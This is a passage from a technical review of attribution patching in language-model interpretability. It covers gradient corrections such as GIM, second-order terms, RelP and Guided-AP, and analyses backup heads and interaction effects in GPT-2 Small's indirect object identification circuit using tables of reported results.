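| Ordinary gradient | −0.059 | −0.118 |
| Gradient with a flattened softmax | −0.250 | −0.500 |

The softmax correction exactly reproduces the result of exact patching, so it also misses nearly all of the joint effect when keys are patched one at a time. It does work when a patched query lowers both scores at once, because it then recomputes all three weights together and gives the full −0.872. Redistribution is therefore mainly a problem for keys, each of which belongs to a single token, and for the earlier components that write to those tokens.

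Edin and colleagues looked for self-repair in seven language models. They counted a case if two or more tokens had attention weights above 0.01 and nearly equal gradients, and if at least one of those weights was among the most important 1%. Self-repair occurred on every input, between 65 and 1,200 times on average, depending on the model and dataset. The counts depend on these cut-offs. In these cases, removing the two largest attention scores together had a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects.

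### GIM's changes to the backward pass

GIM (Gradient Interaction Modifications) makes three changes to the backward pass and leaves the forward pass unchanged. The first is the flattened softmax in the last row of the table. GIM divides the attention scores by a temperature of 2 and recalculates the weights before taking the gradient. In the example, the weights change from 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 to about 0.454, 0.454 and 0.092. Because the third token has a different value from the first two, its larger weight raises the gradient for each of those two tokens from 0.0098 to 0.042.

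The resulting total, −0.500, is closer to the joint effect than the ordinary gradient's total. But each key's score is much further from its exact effect. This fits Zhang and Wang's finding that GIM is usually less accurate than plain attribution patching for single heads. Edin and colleagues say that the right estimate depends on whether the change of interest would affect several attention scores or only one. GIM always assumes that the change affects all the interacting scores, an assumption they acknowledge is naive.

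GIM's second change is to halve the gradient at each product of a query and a key. Suppose the query is 4x and the key is 5x, and x falls from 3 to 0. Their product falls from 180 to 0, but the gradient at x = 3 is 120, so attribution patching predicts a fall of 360. This is twice the true fall, as in the noising example in the first section. In this example, halving the gradient gives the correct fall of 180.

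Halving the gradient is exact only if both factors fall to zero. If x falls from 3 to 1, the product falls by 160, but the ordinary gradient predicts a fall of 240 and the halved gradient predicts 120. If a component affects the query but not the key, the ordinary gradient of the product is exact, so halving it introduces an error. Edin and colleagues call the rule an oversimplification because one component's output may contribute much more to the query than to the key.

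The third change treats the scaling factor in layer normalisation as a constant. When a patch removes one component's contribution, the vector usually gets shorter, and normalisation then amplifies the other components' contributions. Freezing the factor leaves out this compensation. Kramár and colleagues analysed the same change for a single normalisation step and found that it generally helps when the clean and patched vectors are more than 60 degrees apart, but often makes the estimate worse when they are close together. Patching one head or neuron usually changes the residual stream only slightly, so freezing is hard to justify for estimating the effect of a single component. It makes more sense for GIM, which is meant to estimate joint effects.

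### Circuits found with GIM

To find circuits, Edin and colleagues used edge attribution patching with GIM's gradients in place of the ordinary ones. This takes about as long as plain EAP. They tested it on the MIB benchmark and compared it with EAP and EAP-IG. These are some of the circuit performance ratios (CPR), where higher is better:

| Task and model | EAP | EAP-IG | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|
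| IOI, GPT-2 Small | 1.20 | 1.85 | 2.24 |
| IOI, Qwen 2.5 | 0.26 | 1.63 | 2.02 |
| Arithmetic, Llama 3.1 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 1.09 |
| Multiple choice, Llama 3.1 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.65 |
| Harder science, Llama 3.1 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 1.65 |
| Average of all eleven | 0.93 | 1.56 | 2.13 |

GIM beat both methods on all eleven combinations of task and model. Exact edge patching was feasible only on the smaller models. On IOI, it did slightly better than GIM in GPT-2 (2.30) but much worse in Qwen 2.5 (1.21). On the circuit-model distance, where zero is best, GIM and EAP-IG both averaged 0.07 and EAP averaged 0.08. On multiple choice in Llama 3.1, GIM's distance of 0.21 was more than twice EAP's 0.09.

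Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM is better at telling helpful edges from harmful ones. They ranked edges by absolute score when calculating the distance, so getting the sign right did not improve a method's result on that metric. They also object that the metric penalises a method for correctly finding harmful components and including them in the circuit.

The flattened softmax may not account for most of GIM's improvement. The researchers removed GIM's three changes one at a time, but tested each version on ranking input words, which takes less computation than finding circuits. The score measures how much the model's output fell when they removed the highest-ranked words. For Gemma 2 2B on a set of yes-or-no questions, the full method scored 0.59. It scored 0.53 without the flattened softmax, 0.37 without frozen normalisation, and 0.09 without the halving. For Qwen 2.5 1.5B, removing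 the flattened softmax slightly improved the score on five of the six datasets. The changes also seem to depend on one another, since adding just one to ordinary gradients gave small and inconsistent gains.

*Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method that measures joint effects by changing many components at once. The method trains a ranking of the model's components. Each training step picks a random circuit size, partly patches the components according to their rank, and adjusts the ranking so that the model keeps its original answer. The method came first on the benchmark's official leaderboard, with an average CPR of 5.6 against 1.95 for second place, and outperformed GIM in the researchers' own tests. However, CPR, like the circuit-model distance, mostly reflects large circuits, and very high scores at some circuit sizes can make up for poor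 ones at others.

Arora and colleagues also compared their ranking with those from weaker gradient methods. The rankings differed for MLPs but largely matched for attention heads. This comparison treated each head as a single component, so it could not reveal a missed query or key within a head. But it suggests that correcting the attention softmax alone will not fix gradient-based circuits.

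## Measuring and correcting the error for single components

Attribution patching can greatly underestimate the effect of an important component, as it does for one of the attention heads that matter most for indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 Small. Zhang and Wang ranked the model's 144 heads on 50 IOI prompts. Head L4H11 (layer 4, head 11, both counted from zero) came 7th by exact patching, with an effect of 0.765. Attribution patching scored it 0.174 and ranked it 27th, so a researcher who verified only the 20 highest scores would miss it. Researchers have tried to correct such scores with second derivatives, different rules for the backward pass, and a few exact patches.

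Zhang and Wang call L4H11 a duplicate-token head, which detects that a name has occurred before. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) lists it as a previous-token head, which copies information from each token to the next. That fits the diagonal attention pattern that Zhang and Wang plot. Zhang and Wang also swap the labels of L9H9 and L10H7. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), the original analysis of the task, found that L9H9 copies the right name to the output and L10H7 works against it.

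The labels help explain the error, though they don't change the measured effects. In Wang and colleagues' account, previous-token heads help later heads find the repeated name, and those later heads influence where the name-copying heads attend. The output of L4H11 therefore has to pass through the softmax of several later heads before it affects the answer, so a gradient could easily misestimate its effect.

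### The second-order term

For a small enough change δ in an activation, the largest term that attribution patching leaves out is ½ δᵀHδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives. If the slope along the patch kept changing at its initial rate, it would change by δᵀHδ between start and end. Its average over the path would then be the starting slope plus half of that change, hence the ½.

H has an entry for every pair of numbers in the activation, but nobody needs to build it. A Hessian-vector product gives Hδ directly:

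1. Run a backward pass to get the gradient, and keep the record of how the model computed it.
2. Take the dot product of the gradient with δ, which is a single number, and run a second backward pass from that number. The result is Hδ.
3. Take the dot product of Hδ with δ, halve it, and add it to the attribution score.

For L4H11 this adds 0.230, which raises the score to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The 20 heads with the highest corrected scores are the 20 with the largest true effects. Uncorrected attribution patching finds all of them except L4H11.

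However, the corrected score is still only a little over half the true effect. The second-order term accounts for 0.230 of the missing 0.591, or about 39%. Most of the error in Zhang and Wang's main example therefore remains after the correction, although they describe this term as the dominant part of the error.

### A score for flagging bad estimates

The same term gives a warning that needs no exact patching. Zhang and Wang define a reliability score as

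R = |½ δᵀHδ| / |attribution score|

A value near 1 means the omitted term is about as large as the estimate. L4H11 has a reliability score of 0.230/0.174, or 1.32.

Zhang and Wang tested the score on 3,600 results for heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, looking for estimates that were wrong by more than 50%. A threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of these, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that bad. Out of 1,000 estimates, it would flag about 400, including 144 bad ones, and miss about 18 bad ones. The score is therefore reasonable for choosing which estimates to check, but poor for deciding which are wrong. Its mistakes are mostly on components with small effects. Once they set aside the quarter with the smallest effects, the score separated good estimates from bad ones almost perfectly in every model (an AUC above 0.97, against 0.70 for all the Pythia estimates together).

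When a patch is too large for one correction, Zhang and Wang divide the path into K equal steps and recompute the gradient and the second-order term at the start of each. Their bound on the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/K².

The two-token attention head from the previous section shows how the score and the corrections behave. Its output is the attention weight on token A, and d is A's attention score minus B's. These values follow from the softmax formula, not from a trained model:

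| Change in d | Exact effect | Attribution patching | Reliability score | One-step correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to −6 | −0.995 | −0.030 | 6.0 | −0.206 | −0.991 |
| 2 to −6 | −0.878 | −0.840 | 3.0 | −3.399 | −0.907 |
| 0 to −6 | −0.498 | −1.500 | 0.0 | −1.500 | −0.508 |

When the softmax starts out saturated, at d = 6, the reliability score strongly indicates a problem, but a single correction recovers only a fifth of the effect. When it starts at d = 2, attribution patching happens to be nearly right, and the correction makes the estimate almost four times too large. At d = 0, the curve is steepest and its second derivative is zero, so the reliability score indicates no problem even though the estimate is three times too large. Five steps work well in every row.

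*Whose Effect Is It?* avoids second derivatives by taking its gradients at the midpoint between the two activations. For a smooth function and a small patch, this cancels the second-order error and leaves a quarter of the third-order error that a one-step correction leaves. The midpoint method fails on large patches too. In the first row of the table, the midpoint is at the steepest part of the curve, so the estimate would be −3.

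### Errors across models and tasks

Zhang and Wang's main measure takes the five heads with the largest true effects, averages the absolute error of their scores, and divides it by the range of true effects. These are some of the results, in percent:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One step | Five steps | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 54.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | 30.6 |
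| GPT-2 Small, greater-than | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 41.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, factual recall | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | 71.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B, factual recall | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | 89.5 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 34.1 |

On the IOI task, five steps remove 82% of the error in Llama 3.1 8B. In Pythia-410M, a single step more than doubles the error, much as in the second row of the softmax table, but five steps bring it back below its original level. Zhang and Wang attribute the increase to patches so large that the expansion breaks down.

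The correction hardly reduces the error on factual recall, and curvature is probably not the reason. Zhang and Wang also applied integrated gradients to one head at a time, which approaches the exact effect as the number of steps grows. On Gemma 2 2B's factual prompts, its error was 40.6%, against 40.7% for the five-step correction. The two methods also agreed to within half a point on the factual prompts for Pythia-410M and Qwen2.5 1.5B, with errors of about 64% and 32%. On IOI in Pythia-410M, increasing integrated gradients from 10 steps to 35 did not reduce the error, which went from 17.3% to 18.5%. Both methods should converge on the exact effect, but they agree with each other and not with the reference values, so the estimates and the exact patches may not correspond to quite the same change to the model.

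GIM did worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of the 13 combinations of model and task, and it usually found fewer of the most important heads. These results are weaker evidence against GIM than they appear, because Edin and colleagues designed it to estimate the joint effect of interacting components, which counts as error when its estimates are compared with single-head patches.

Better estimates for single edges seem to help find circuits. On the MIB benchmark, Zhang and Wang's five-step scores outperformed edge attribution patching and its integrated-gradients version on both faithfulness measures in five of six settings. The exception was IOI in Gemma 2 2B, where the integrated-gradients version had a higher circuit performance ratio (3.29 against 2.15).

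### Is the curvature local or downstream?

Zhang and Wang conclude that most of the error comes from the network downstream of the patched component, not from curvature at the component. If they are right, repairs such as AtP*, which recomputes the softmax next to a query or key, must be incomplete. Their evidence for this conclusion is weaker than the evidence in the rest of the paper.

Consider an MLP neuron with input z and activation function f, and let m be the metric as a function of the neuron's output. The chain rule gives the curvature of the metric with respect to z:

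M″(z) = m″ · f′(z)² + m′ · f″(z)

The term with m″ comes from the downstream network, and the term with f″ comes from the neuron's own activation function, scaled by the downstream slope m′. Zhang and Wang compared M″ with f″ alone and found that M″ was 2 to 66 times larger and that the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting the scores with f″ alone produced errors above 750%.

But f″ must be multiplied by m′ to measure the local contribution. If the rest of the network only multiplied the neuron's output by 0.01, all the curvature would be local, but a correction based on f″ alone would be a hundred times too large.

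The paper's appendix contains a better test, because it scores neurons both before and after their activation function. These are the median relative errors for Pythia-410M:

| Component | Attribution patching | One-step correction |
|---|---|---|
| Head output | 4.1% | 1.1% |
| Neuron before its activation function | 35.2% | 11.7% |
| Neuron after its activation function | 4.3% | 4.0% |
| Residual stream | 45.4% | 13.6% |

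Replacing a neuron's input with its value from another prompt has exactly the same effect as replacing its output with the corresponding value, and the downstream network is the same in both cases. The only difference is that the gradient for the input must also pass through the activation function. This raises the error from 4.3% to 35.2%, and from 6.2% to 35.4% in Pythia-2.8B, so most of the error for neuron inputs comes from the activation function.

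For attention heads, the error must arise downstream, because Zhang and Wang patch a head's output after the softmax has set the attention weights, where no local non-linearity remains. They did not test queries and keys, where Kramár and colleagues found many of the worst misses. A key feeds directly into a softmax, as a neuron's input feeds directly into its activation function, so one would expect local curvature to matter there too.

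Zhang and Wang also left AtP* out of the main error comparison because it works on different components. In a smaller test on Pythia-410M, their own version of AtP* lowered the error on heads from 4.4% to 2.9%, while the second-order correction lowered it to 1.0%. However, they describe GradDrop as suppressing gradients from components whose activation region changes, whereas in Kramár and colleagues' method it blocks the gradient through one layer at a time. The test is therefore weak evidence about the original AtP*. GIM's error in the same test was 2.6%, lower than that of plain attribution patching, so the ranking of methods seems to depend on which heads and prompts are averaged.

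### Replacing gradients with propagation rules

A correction can also keep attribution patching's single backward pass and change what that pass computes. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, took their rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique that divides a network's output among its inputs one layer at a time. A component's score is still the change in its activation times a coefficient, but the coefficient comes from these rules:

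| Operation | Rule in the backward pass |
|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | Treat the scaling factor as a constant |
| Activation function | Use the ratio of output to input in place of the slope |
| Gate that multiplies two values | Halve the gradient |
| Linear map | Use the ordinary gradient |

GIM also freezes normalisation and halves products. RelP does not modify the attention softmax. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues describe a rule that would freeze the attention weights but did not use it in their experiments.

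The rule for activation functions handles one kind of flat region. GPT-2's activation function, GELU, has its lowest point near −0.75, where its value is −0.170 and its slope is almost zero. If a patch moves the input from −0.75 to 0, the output rises by 0.170, but attribution patching predicts almost no change. The rule instead multiplies the step of 0.75 by the ratio of output to input, 0.227, which gives the correct 0.170. The rule is exact for any patch to zero, but a patch copies a value from another prompt, and that value is rarely zero. If the patch moves the input from −0.75 to 2, the output rises by 2.12 and the rule predicts only 0.62.

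Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared the scores with exact patching on 100 pairs of IOI prompts. These are some of the correlations, rounded to two decimal places, with attribution patching first and RelP second:

| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75, 0.97 | 0.98, 0.96 | 0.20, 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74, 0.85 | 0.46, 0.97 | 0.01, 0.96 |
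| Gemma 2 2B | 0.39, 0.77 | 0.94, 0.96 | 0.91, 0.95 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.23, 0.55 | 0.40, 0.57 | 0.47, 0.62 |

Across eight models and three types of component, RelP had the higher correlation in every case but one, attention outputs in GPT-2 Small. The most striking improvement was for MLPs in GPT-2 Large, from 0.006 to 0.956. A few badly misjudged values can ruin a correlation, so attribution patching is probably still useful for some MLPs in that model. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues single out the first MLP as one where attribution patching's estimates are unreliable, as Nanda had done for GPT-2 Small.

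The gains are largest for the residual stream and the MLPs, where patches can greatly change the activations. This agrees with Kramár and colleagues' finding that freezing normalisation helps mainly when the clean and patched vectors point in very different directions.

Correlation is also unaffected by errors of scale. If every score were half the true effect, the correlation would be perfect, but the error by Zhang and Wang's measure would be large. The two papers' figures are therefore not comparable, and Zhang and Wang's error table includes neither RelP nor AtP*.

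RelP has also done well on circuits made of sparse autoencoder features. For subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, its circuits were about as faithful as those from integrated gradients with ten steps, and it needed only as much computation as ordinary attribution patching. The clearest evidence that RelP is not reliable everywhere comes from Qwen2 7B, where none of its correlations exceeds 0.63.

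The accuracy of plain attribution patching varies just as much between models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared it with exact patching in two models that control robots. In GR00T N1.7, the results of the two methods correlated at 0.946. In π0.5, attribution patching predicted that one type of perturbation would have the largest positive effect, but the exact effect was negative.

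### Learning the error from a few exact patches

Patching a component exactly gives its true effect, and the difference between that effect and the component's attribution score is the score's error. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) uses these errors to correct the scores of components that have not been patched. The method, Guided-AP, works because many components' errors have the same sign on a single prompt, and because a component's error tends to be similar across prompts for one task.

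For a single prompt, they work on one layer of MLP neurons at a time, with 256 exact patches to spend:

1. Sort the neurons by the size of their attribution scores, divide them into eight equal groups, and patch eight neurons from each group.
2. Take the median error of these 64 neurons and add it to the score of every neuron that remains unpatched.
3. Spend the other 192 patches on the neurons with the largest scores.

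The obvious alternative to Guided-AP is to use the same running time to patch the components with the largest scores exactly, and leave the other scores unchanged. Compared with that, Guided-AP reduced the average error in Gemma 2 9B by 17% on IOI, 26% on factual recall and 20% on subject–verb agreement. In Qwen3-32B, it reduced the error by between 14% and 18%.

The 64 sampled neurons have to be typical for the correction to work. When the researchers instead used the median error of the neurons with the largest scores, the correction raised the error in eight of nine settings and nearly doubled it on IOI in Gemma.

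They also timed several methods on 30 IOI prompts in Gemma 2 9B. The error here is the total absolute error divided by the total size of the true effects:

| Method | Error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.47% | 0.3 |
| Exact patches of the largest scores | 1.29% | 2.6 |
| One-step second-order correction of 256 neurons | 1.32% | 18.7 |
| Five-step correction of 256 neurons | 1.31% | 169.2 |
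| Guided-AP | 0.95% | 2.7 |
| Exact patching of all 14,336 neurons | 0% | 125.2 |

On all three tasks, the five-step correction of 256 neurons took longer than patching every neuron in the layer exactly. Zhang and Wang presented second-order corrections as the practical choice for large models. Their main comparison was with integrated gradients run on one head at a time, which they estimated would take about 25 GPU-days per task on an 8-billion-parameter model. But exact patching takes only one forward pass per component, and on the attention heads of Qwen3-8B, one Hessian-vector product took about as long as 15 exact patches. A second-order correction therefore saves time only if one product is used for many components at once, and then each component's share also includes its interactions with the others.

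The table also shows that attribution patching was already within 1.5% of the exact values, and that both Guided-AP and the simpler alternative found nearly all of the ten most important neurons. Guided-AP mainly improves the estimates for the thousands of neurons with small effects. This helps when adding up those effects, but does little to help find the few neurons that matter most.

### Correcting averages over many prompts

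The gains are larger for average effects over a dataset. Zhang and colleagues patched attention heads on 50 calibration prompts, recorded each head's average error, and added it to the head's average attribution score on 100 new prompts. Suppose a head's exact effect averages 0.9 on the calibration prompts and its attribution score averages 0.6. The score is 0.3 too low, so if it averages 0.5 on the new prompts, the corrected value is 0.8.

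On factual recall, this correction reduced the error in the average effects by 75% in Qwen3-8B and 79% in Qwen2.5 7B, with no exact patches on the new prompts. Using the calibration measurements alone as the average effects gave 6 to 15 times more error than the correction did. A head's effect can vary a lot between prompts, so a few measurements don't estimate its average well. The correction instead uses attribution scores from all the new prompts, and needs the calibration data only to estimate the error in those scores.

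On IOI in Qwen2.5 7B, the same procedure raised the error by 52%. A correction helps only if it has the same sign as the true average error and is less than twice its size. Zhang and colleagues think biased sampling caused the failure. They chose heads to patch by the size of the heads' attribution scores on each calibration prompt, so they tended to measure a head on prompts where its score was unusually large. The errors on those prompts may not be typical of the rest.

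An alternative version supports this explanation. It estimates the second-order error of every head, using Hessian-vector products with random directions, so it does not select heads by their scores. On IOI in Qwen2.5 7B, it reduced the error by about 8%. Its estimates are less precise, though, and on factual recall it reduced the error by only 46%. Neither version clearly improved the averages on subject–verb agreement.

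Where the correction helps, Zhang and colleagues estimate that an analysis must cover between about 500 and 2,700 prompts before calibration beats exactly patching the components with the largest scores, given the same total computation. For an analysis of 100 prompts, exact patching does better in every setting.

Choosing heads by their scores also leaves the problem of missed components largely unsolved. The researchers spread 1,600 exact patches over 50 prompts, so they measured only the 32 highest-scoring heads on each prompt. On factual recall in Qwen3-8B, that covered 145 of the model's 1,152 heads, and the others kept their original averages. A head like L4H11 can still be corrected if its score is high enough on some of the calibration prompts. But if attribution patching scores a head near zero on all of them, Guided-AP never patches it and so can't detect that the score is wrong.

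## Backup heads and interactions in the indirect object circuit

Most of the corrections described so far try to bring attribution patching closer to exact patching of one component at a time, but exact patching can also mislead. In GPT-2 Small, replacing the output of head L9H9 with its value from a prompt with unrelated names lowers the model's score on indirect object identification (IOI) by only 0.294. Copying the head's normal output into the run on the unrelated prompt raises the score by 2.575. These two exact figures differ because the effect of L9H9 depends on what the other heads are doing, and even a perfect gradient method would reproduce only one of them.

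### The 26 heads

Wang and colleagues traced indirect object identification (IOI) to 26 of GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads. Given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", these heads detect the repeated name (John), reduce attention to it, and copy the other name (Mary) to the output. The correct name's logit is higher than the repeated name's on 99.3% of prompts, and 3.56 higher on average.

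| Group | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | Mark the word after the first "John" as following "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first |
| Induction | 4 | Detect the repetition using the previous-token heads' output |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John", the subject |
| Name mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
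| Negative name mover | 2 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Mostly copy names, with more influence once the name movers are gone |

The researchers worked backwards from the output, looking first for heads that affect the logits directly, then for heads that affect those heads' queries, and so on. At each step they changed a head's output only along the route they were testing. The replacement values came from prompts with the same grammar but three unrelated names, none repeated. To switch off a head entirely, they replaced its output with its average over such prompts.

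### How the backup heads came to light

To check that they had not missed any name movers, Wang and colleagues switched off all three at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads now supplied the name. They classed eight of these heads as backup name movers, using a cut-off they call arbitrary. Four behave much like the name movers, two attend equally to both names, and two attend mainly to "John".

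The usual test of a circuit, which compares its performance with the full model's, would have missed this gap. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, while the 26-head circuit fell 0.46 short. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested completeness by switching off the same heads in the circuit and the full model and checking whether the two still agreed. The 26-head circuit passed when they removed random sets of heads or whole groups. But a greedy search found sets whose removal made the two differ by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

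Wang and colleagues guessed that the backup heads arose from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Some compensation occurs without backup heads. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) attributes part of it to the final layer normalisation. Suppose a head contributes 1 to a logit difference of 4, and removing it shortens the residual stream by 5%. Normalisation then scales the remaining 3 up to about 3.16.

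Compensation is usually incomplete, so removing a component that has a backup may still have an effect. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which other components made up for about 70% of what the removed component had contributed.

### AND gates, OR gates and dormant backups

The simplest examples have two components, A and B, and an output that is 0 on the corrupted prompt. In an AND gate, the output is 1 only if both components carry the clean signal. In an OR gate, either is enough. In an additive gate, each contributes 1. The last row of the table adds a dormant backup, which writes the answer only if the prompt contains the answer and A has not written it. The entries give the size of the change in the output.

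| Arrangement | Denoise A | Denoise B | Noise A | Noise B | Noise both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Additive | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| A with dormant backup B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

As in the first section's examples, denoising misses the inputs to an AND gate and noising misses those to an OR gate. Both miss B, the dormant backup. B writes nothing on the clean prompt, because A is working, and nothing on the corrupted prompt, because the answer is not there to copy. Patching B in either direction therefore changes nothing. A researcher can see B's role only by disabling A as well.

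A better gradient would not help with these misses. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, built an OR gate into a one-layer transformer with the function

m(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

where x is the sum of two heads' outputs and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. With both heads at 1, x is 2 and the function is flat, so edge attribution patching scores each head zero. Removing one head lowers x to 1 and leaves m at 1, so zero is also the exact effect.

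### Two exact effects for one head

Most real heads fall somewhere between these cases. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) separate a head's own effect from the part that depends on the rest of the model. Write Y(r, h) for the logit difference when the head's output comes from prompt h and everything else runs on prompt r. Then

pure effect = Y(corrupted, clean) − Y(corrupted, corrupted)

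noising effect = Y(clean, clean) − Y(clean, corrupted)

interaction = noising effect − pure effect

Denoising measures the pure effect, and noising measures the pure effect plus the interaction. For L9H9, the noising effect is 2.575 − 2.281 = 0.294. In the simple examples, the interaction for each input is +1 in an AND gate, −1 in an OR gate, and 0 in an additive gate.

The researchers measured all 144 heads on 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts, using unrelated names in the corrupted prompts. These are some of the results, with each head's rank in brackets:

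| Head | Group | Pure effect | Interaction | Noising effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 (1) | −2.281 | 0.294 (12) |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 (2) | −1.558 | −0.473 (142) |
| L10H10 | Backup | 0.481 (4) | −0.368 | 0.113 (20) |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | 1.236 | 1.214 (1) |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 (19) | 1.062 | 1.082 (2) |
| L4H11 | Previous-token | 0.001 (62) | 0.451 | 0.451 (7) |
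| L10H7 | Negative | −1.614 (144) | 0.365 | −1.249 (144) |

L9H6 is a more extreme case than L9H9. It has the second-largest pure effect in the model, but corrupting its output on a clean prompt improves the answer. Keeping only the 26 heads with the highest noising effects would discard one of the three name movers. L4H11, which attribution patching underestimated in the previous section, ranks 7th under noising but has almost no effect under denoising.

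Whether denoising or noising measures the "pure" effect depends on which prompt is the baseline, so the term doesn't imply that denoising is more correct. If the clean and corrupted prompts swap roles, the noising effect becomes the pure effect with its sign reversed. Each method measures the head's effect in one context, and the interaction is the difference between the effects in the two contexts.

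### The interaction as a product of two changes

Information can reach later layers without passing through the patched head, because the residual stream carries it past and other heads in the same layer add to it. Let δ_M be the difference between the head's clean and corrupted outputs, and let δ_B be the difference in everything that bypasses the head. Vaidyanathan and colleagues proved that

interaction = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

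H̄ is the Hessian of the metric, averaged over the parallelogram whose corners are the residual stream's values in the four runs. Here, the component's change multiplies the change in everything else, whereas the correction for a single component in the previous section used the component's own change twice.

An interaction can therefore exist even when the metric is exactly linear in the component. If x and y in the first section's product xy come from separate heads, attribution patching computes each head's effect exactly. But noising x has an effect of 1 and denoising it has an effect of 0, so the interaction is 1.

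The interaction is zero if the head's output is the same on both prompts, or if everything that bypasses the head is the same. It is also zero if the effects of the two changes add up, which can happen even when the metric is nonlinear. For example, if the metric were x² + y², attribution patching would misestimate the effect of changing x because of the curvature, but that effect would be the same for any value of y.

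The researchers gradually moved the patched output of each of six IOI heads with different roles from its clean value to its corrupted one. The interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance, as the formula predicts if the curvature stays about the same. The interaction was negative for L9H9 and positive for L8H6.

### How far the two rankings disagree

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also ranked the heads by each effect on several tasks and compared the rankings using a correlation, where 1 means that the two orders are identical.

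| Task | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | GPT-2 Small | 0.996 |
| IOI, with the two names swapped | GPT-2 Small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | GPT-2 Small | 0.603 |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 Small | 0.513 |
| IOI, with unrelated names | GPT-2 Small | 0.509 |
| IOI, with unrelated names | GPT-2 Medium | 0.15 |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

The researchers attribute the differences mainly to how similar the two prompts are. That fits the two versions of IOI, but the number of changed words predicts the correlation poorly. The corrupted greater-than prompt changes only the last two digits of a year, yet its correlation is about as low as for IOI with three new names. According to the formula, the differences depend on how far the activations move and how strongly later layers combine the changes.

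A rank correlation also gives unimportant heads the same weight as important ones, and tiny differences can reorder the unimportant heads. The disagreement about important heads is therefore probably smaller than the low correlations suggest, although the L9H6 result shows that some of it is real.

Using more similar clean and corrupted prompts reduces the interaction but also makes part of the circuit harder to detect. If the corrupted prompt only swaps the two names, "John" or "Mary" still occurs twice, so the prompts differ less for heads that only detect repetition. In this case, all four induction heads fall outside the top 26 under noising, including L5H5, which ranks second when the corrupted prompt has unrelated names.

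Ranking by pure effect also leaves out much of the circuit. Noising places all nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads in the top 26, but the pure effect places only L5H5 there. Vaidyanathan and colleagues explain that these heads have nothing to act on in a prompt without a repeated name. The corrupted prompt also contains neither "Mary" nor "John", so even if restoring the signal that a name was repeated redirects the name movers' attention, they can still only copy unrelated names. L9H9 has a large pure effect because its clean output already contains "Mary".

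### Removing groups of heads

Heads that interact with the rest of the model also interact with one another. Vaidyanathan and colleagues define the cross-interaction between two heads or groups of heads as the effect of noising both together minus the sum of the effects of noising each separately. In the simple examples, its sign is the opposite of the interaction's. It is −1 for an AND gate, because noising the second input does no further damage, and +1 for an OR gate, because noising only one input does no damage.

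On the same 1,000 IOI prompt pairs, they replaced the outputs of three groups of heads with values from the corrupted prompts:

| Heads replaced | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The 26 circuit heads | 4.75 |
| The 118 other heads | 1.44 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

Replacing all the heads therefore does less damage than replacing only the circuit, as it did in 860 of the 1,000 pairs. If the starting difference is near the 3.56 that Wang and colleagues measured, the loss of 3.68 from replacing all the heads leaves the two names almost equally likely, while the loss of 4.75 from replacing only the circuit makes the wrong name more likely. The other 118 heads push the output towards the correct name when the circuit is intact, but towards the wrong name when the circuit is replaced. The cross-interaction between the two groups is −2.52.

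Removing the other 118 heads lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit is already gone, which limits what a faithfulness score can establish.

Group ablation also shows which heads depend on each other. All 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head with a duplicate-token, induction or previous-token head have negative cross-interactions, as expected when one head needs the other's output. The strongest is −0.503, between L8H6 and L5H5.

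The results for the backup heads are more surprising. This table gives the noising effect of several heads before and after the researchers removed the three name movers:

| Head | Group | Name movers intact | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| L10H10 | Backup | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| L10H1 | Backup | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| L10H6 | Backup | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| L10H2 | Backup | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| L11H2 | Backup | −0.36 | 0.24 |
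| L10H7 | Negative | −1.25 | 0.27 |

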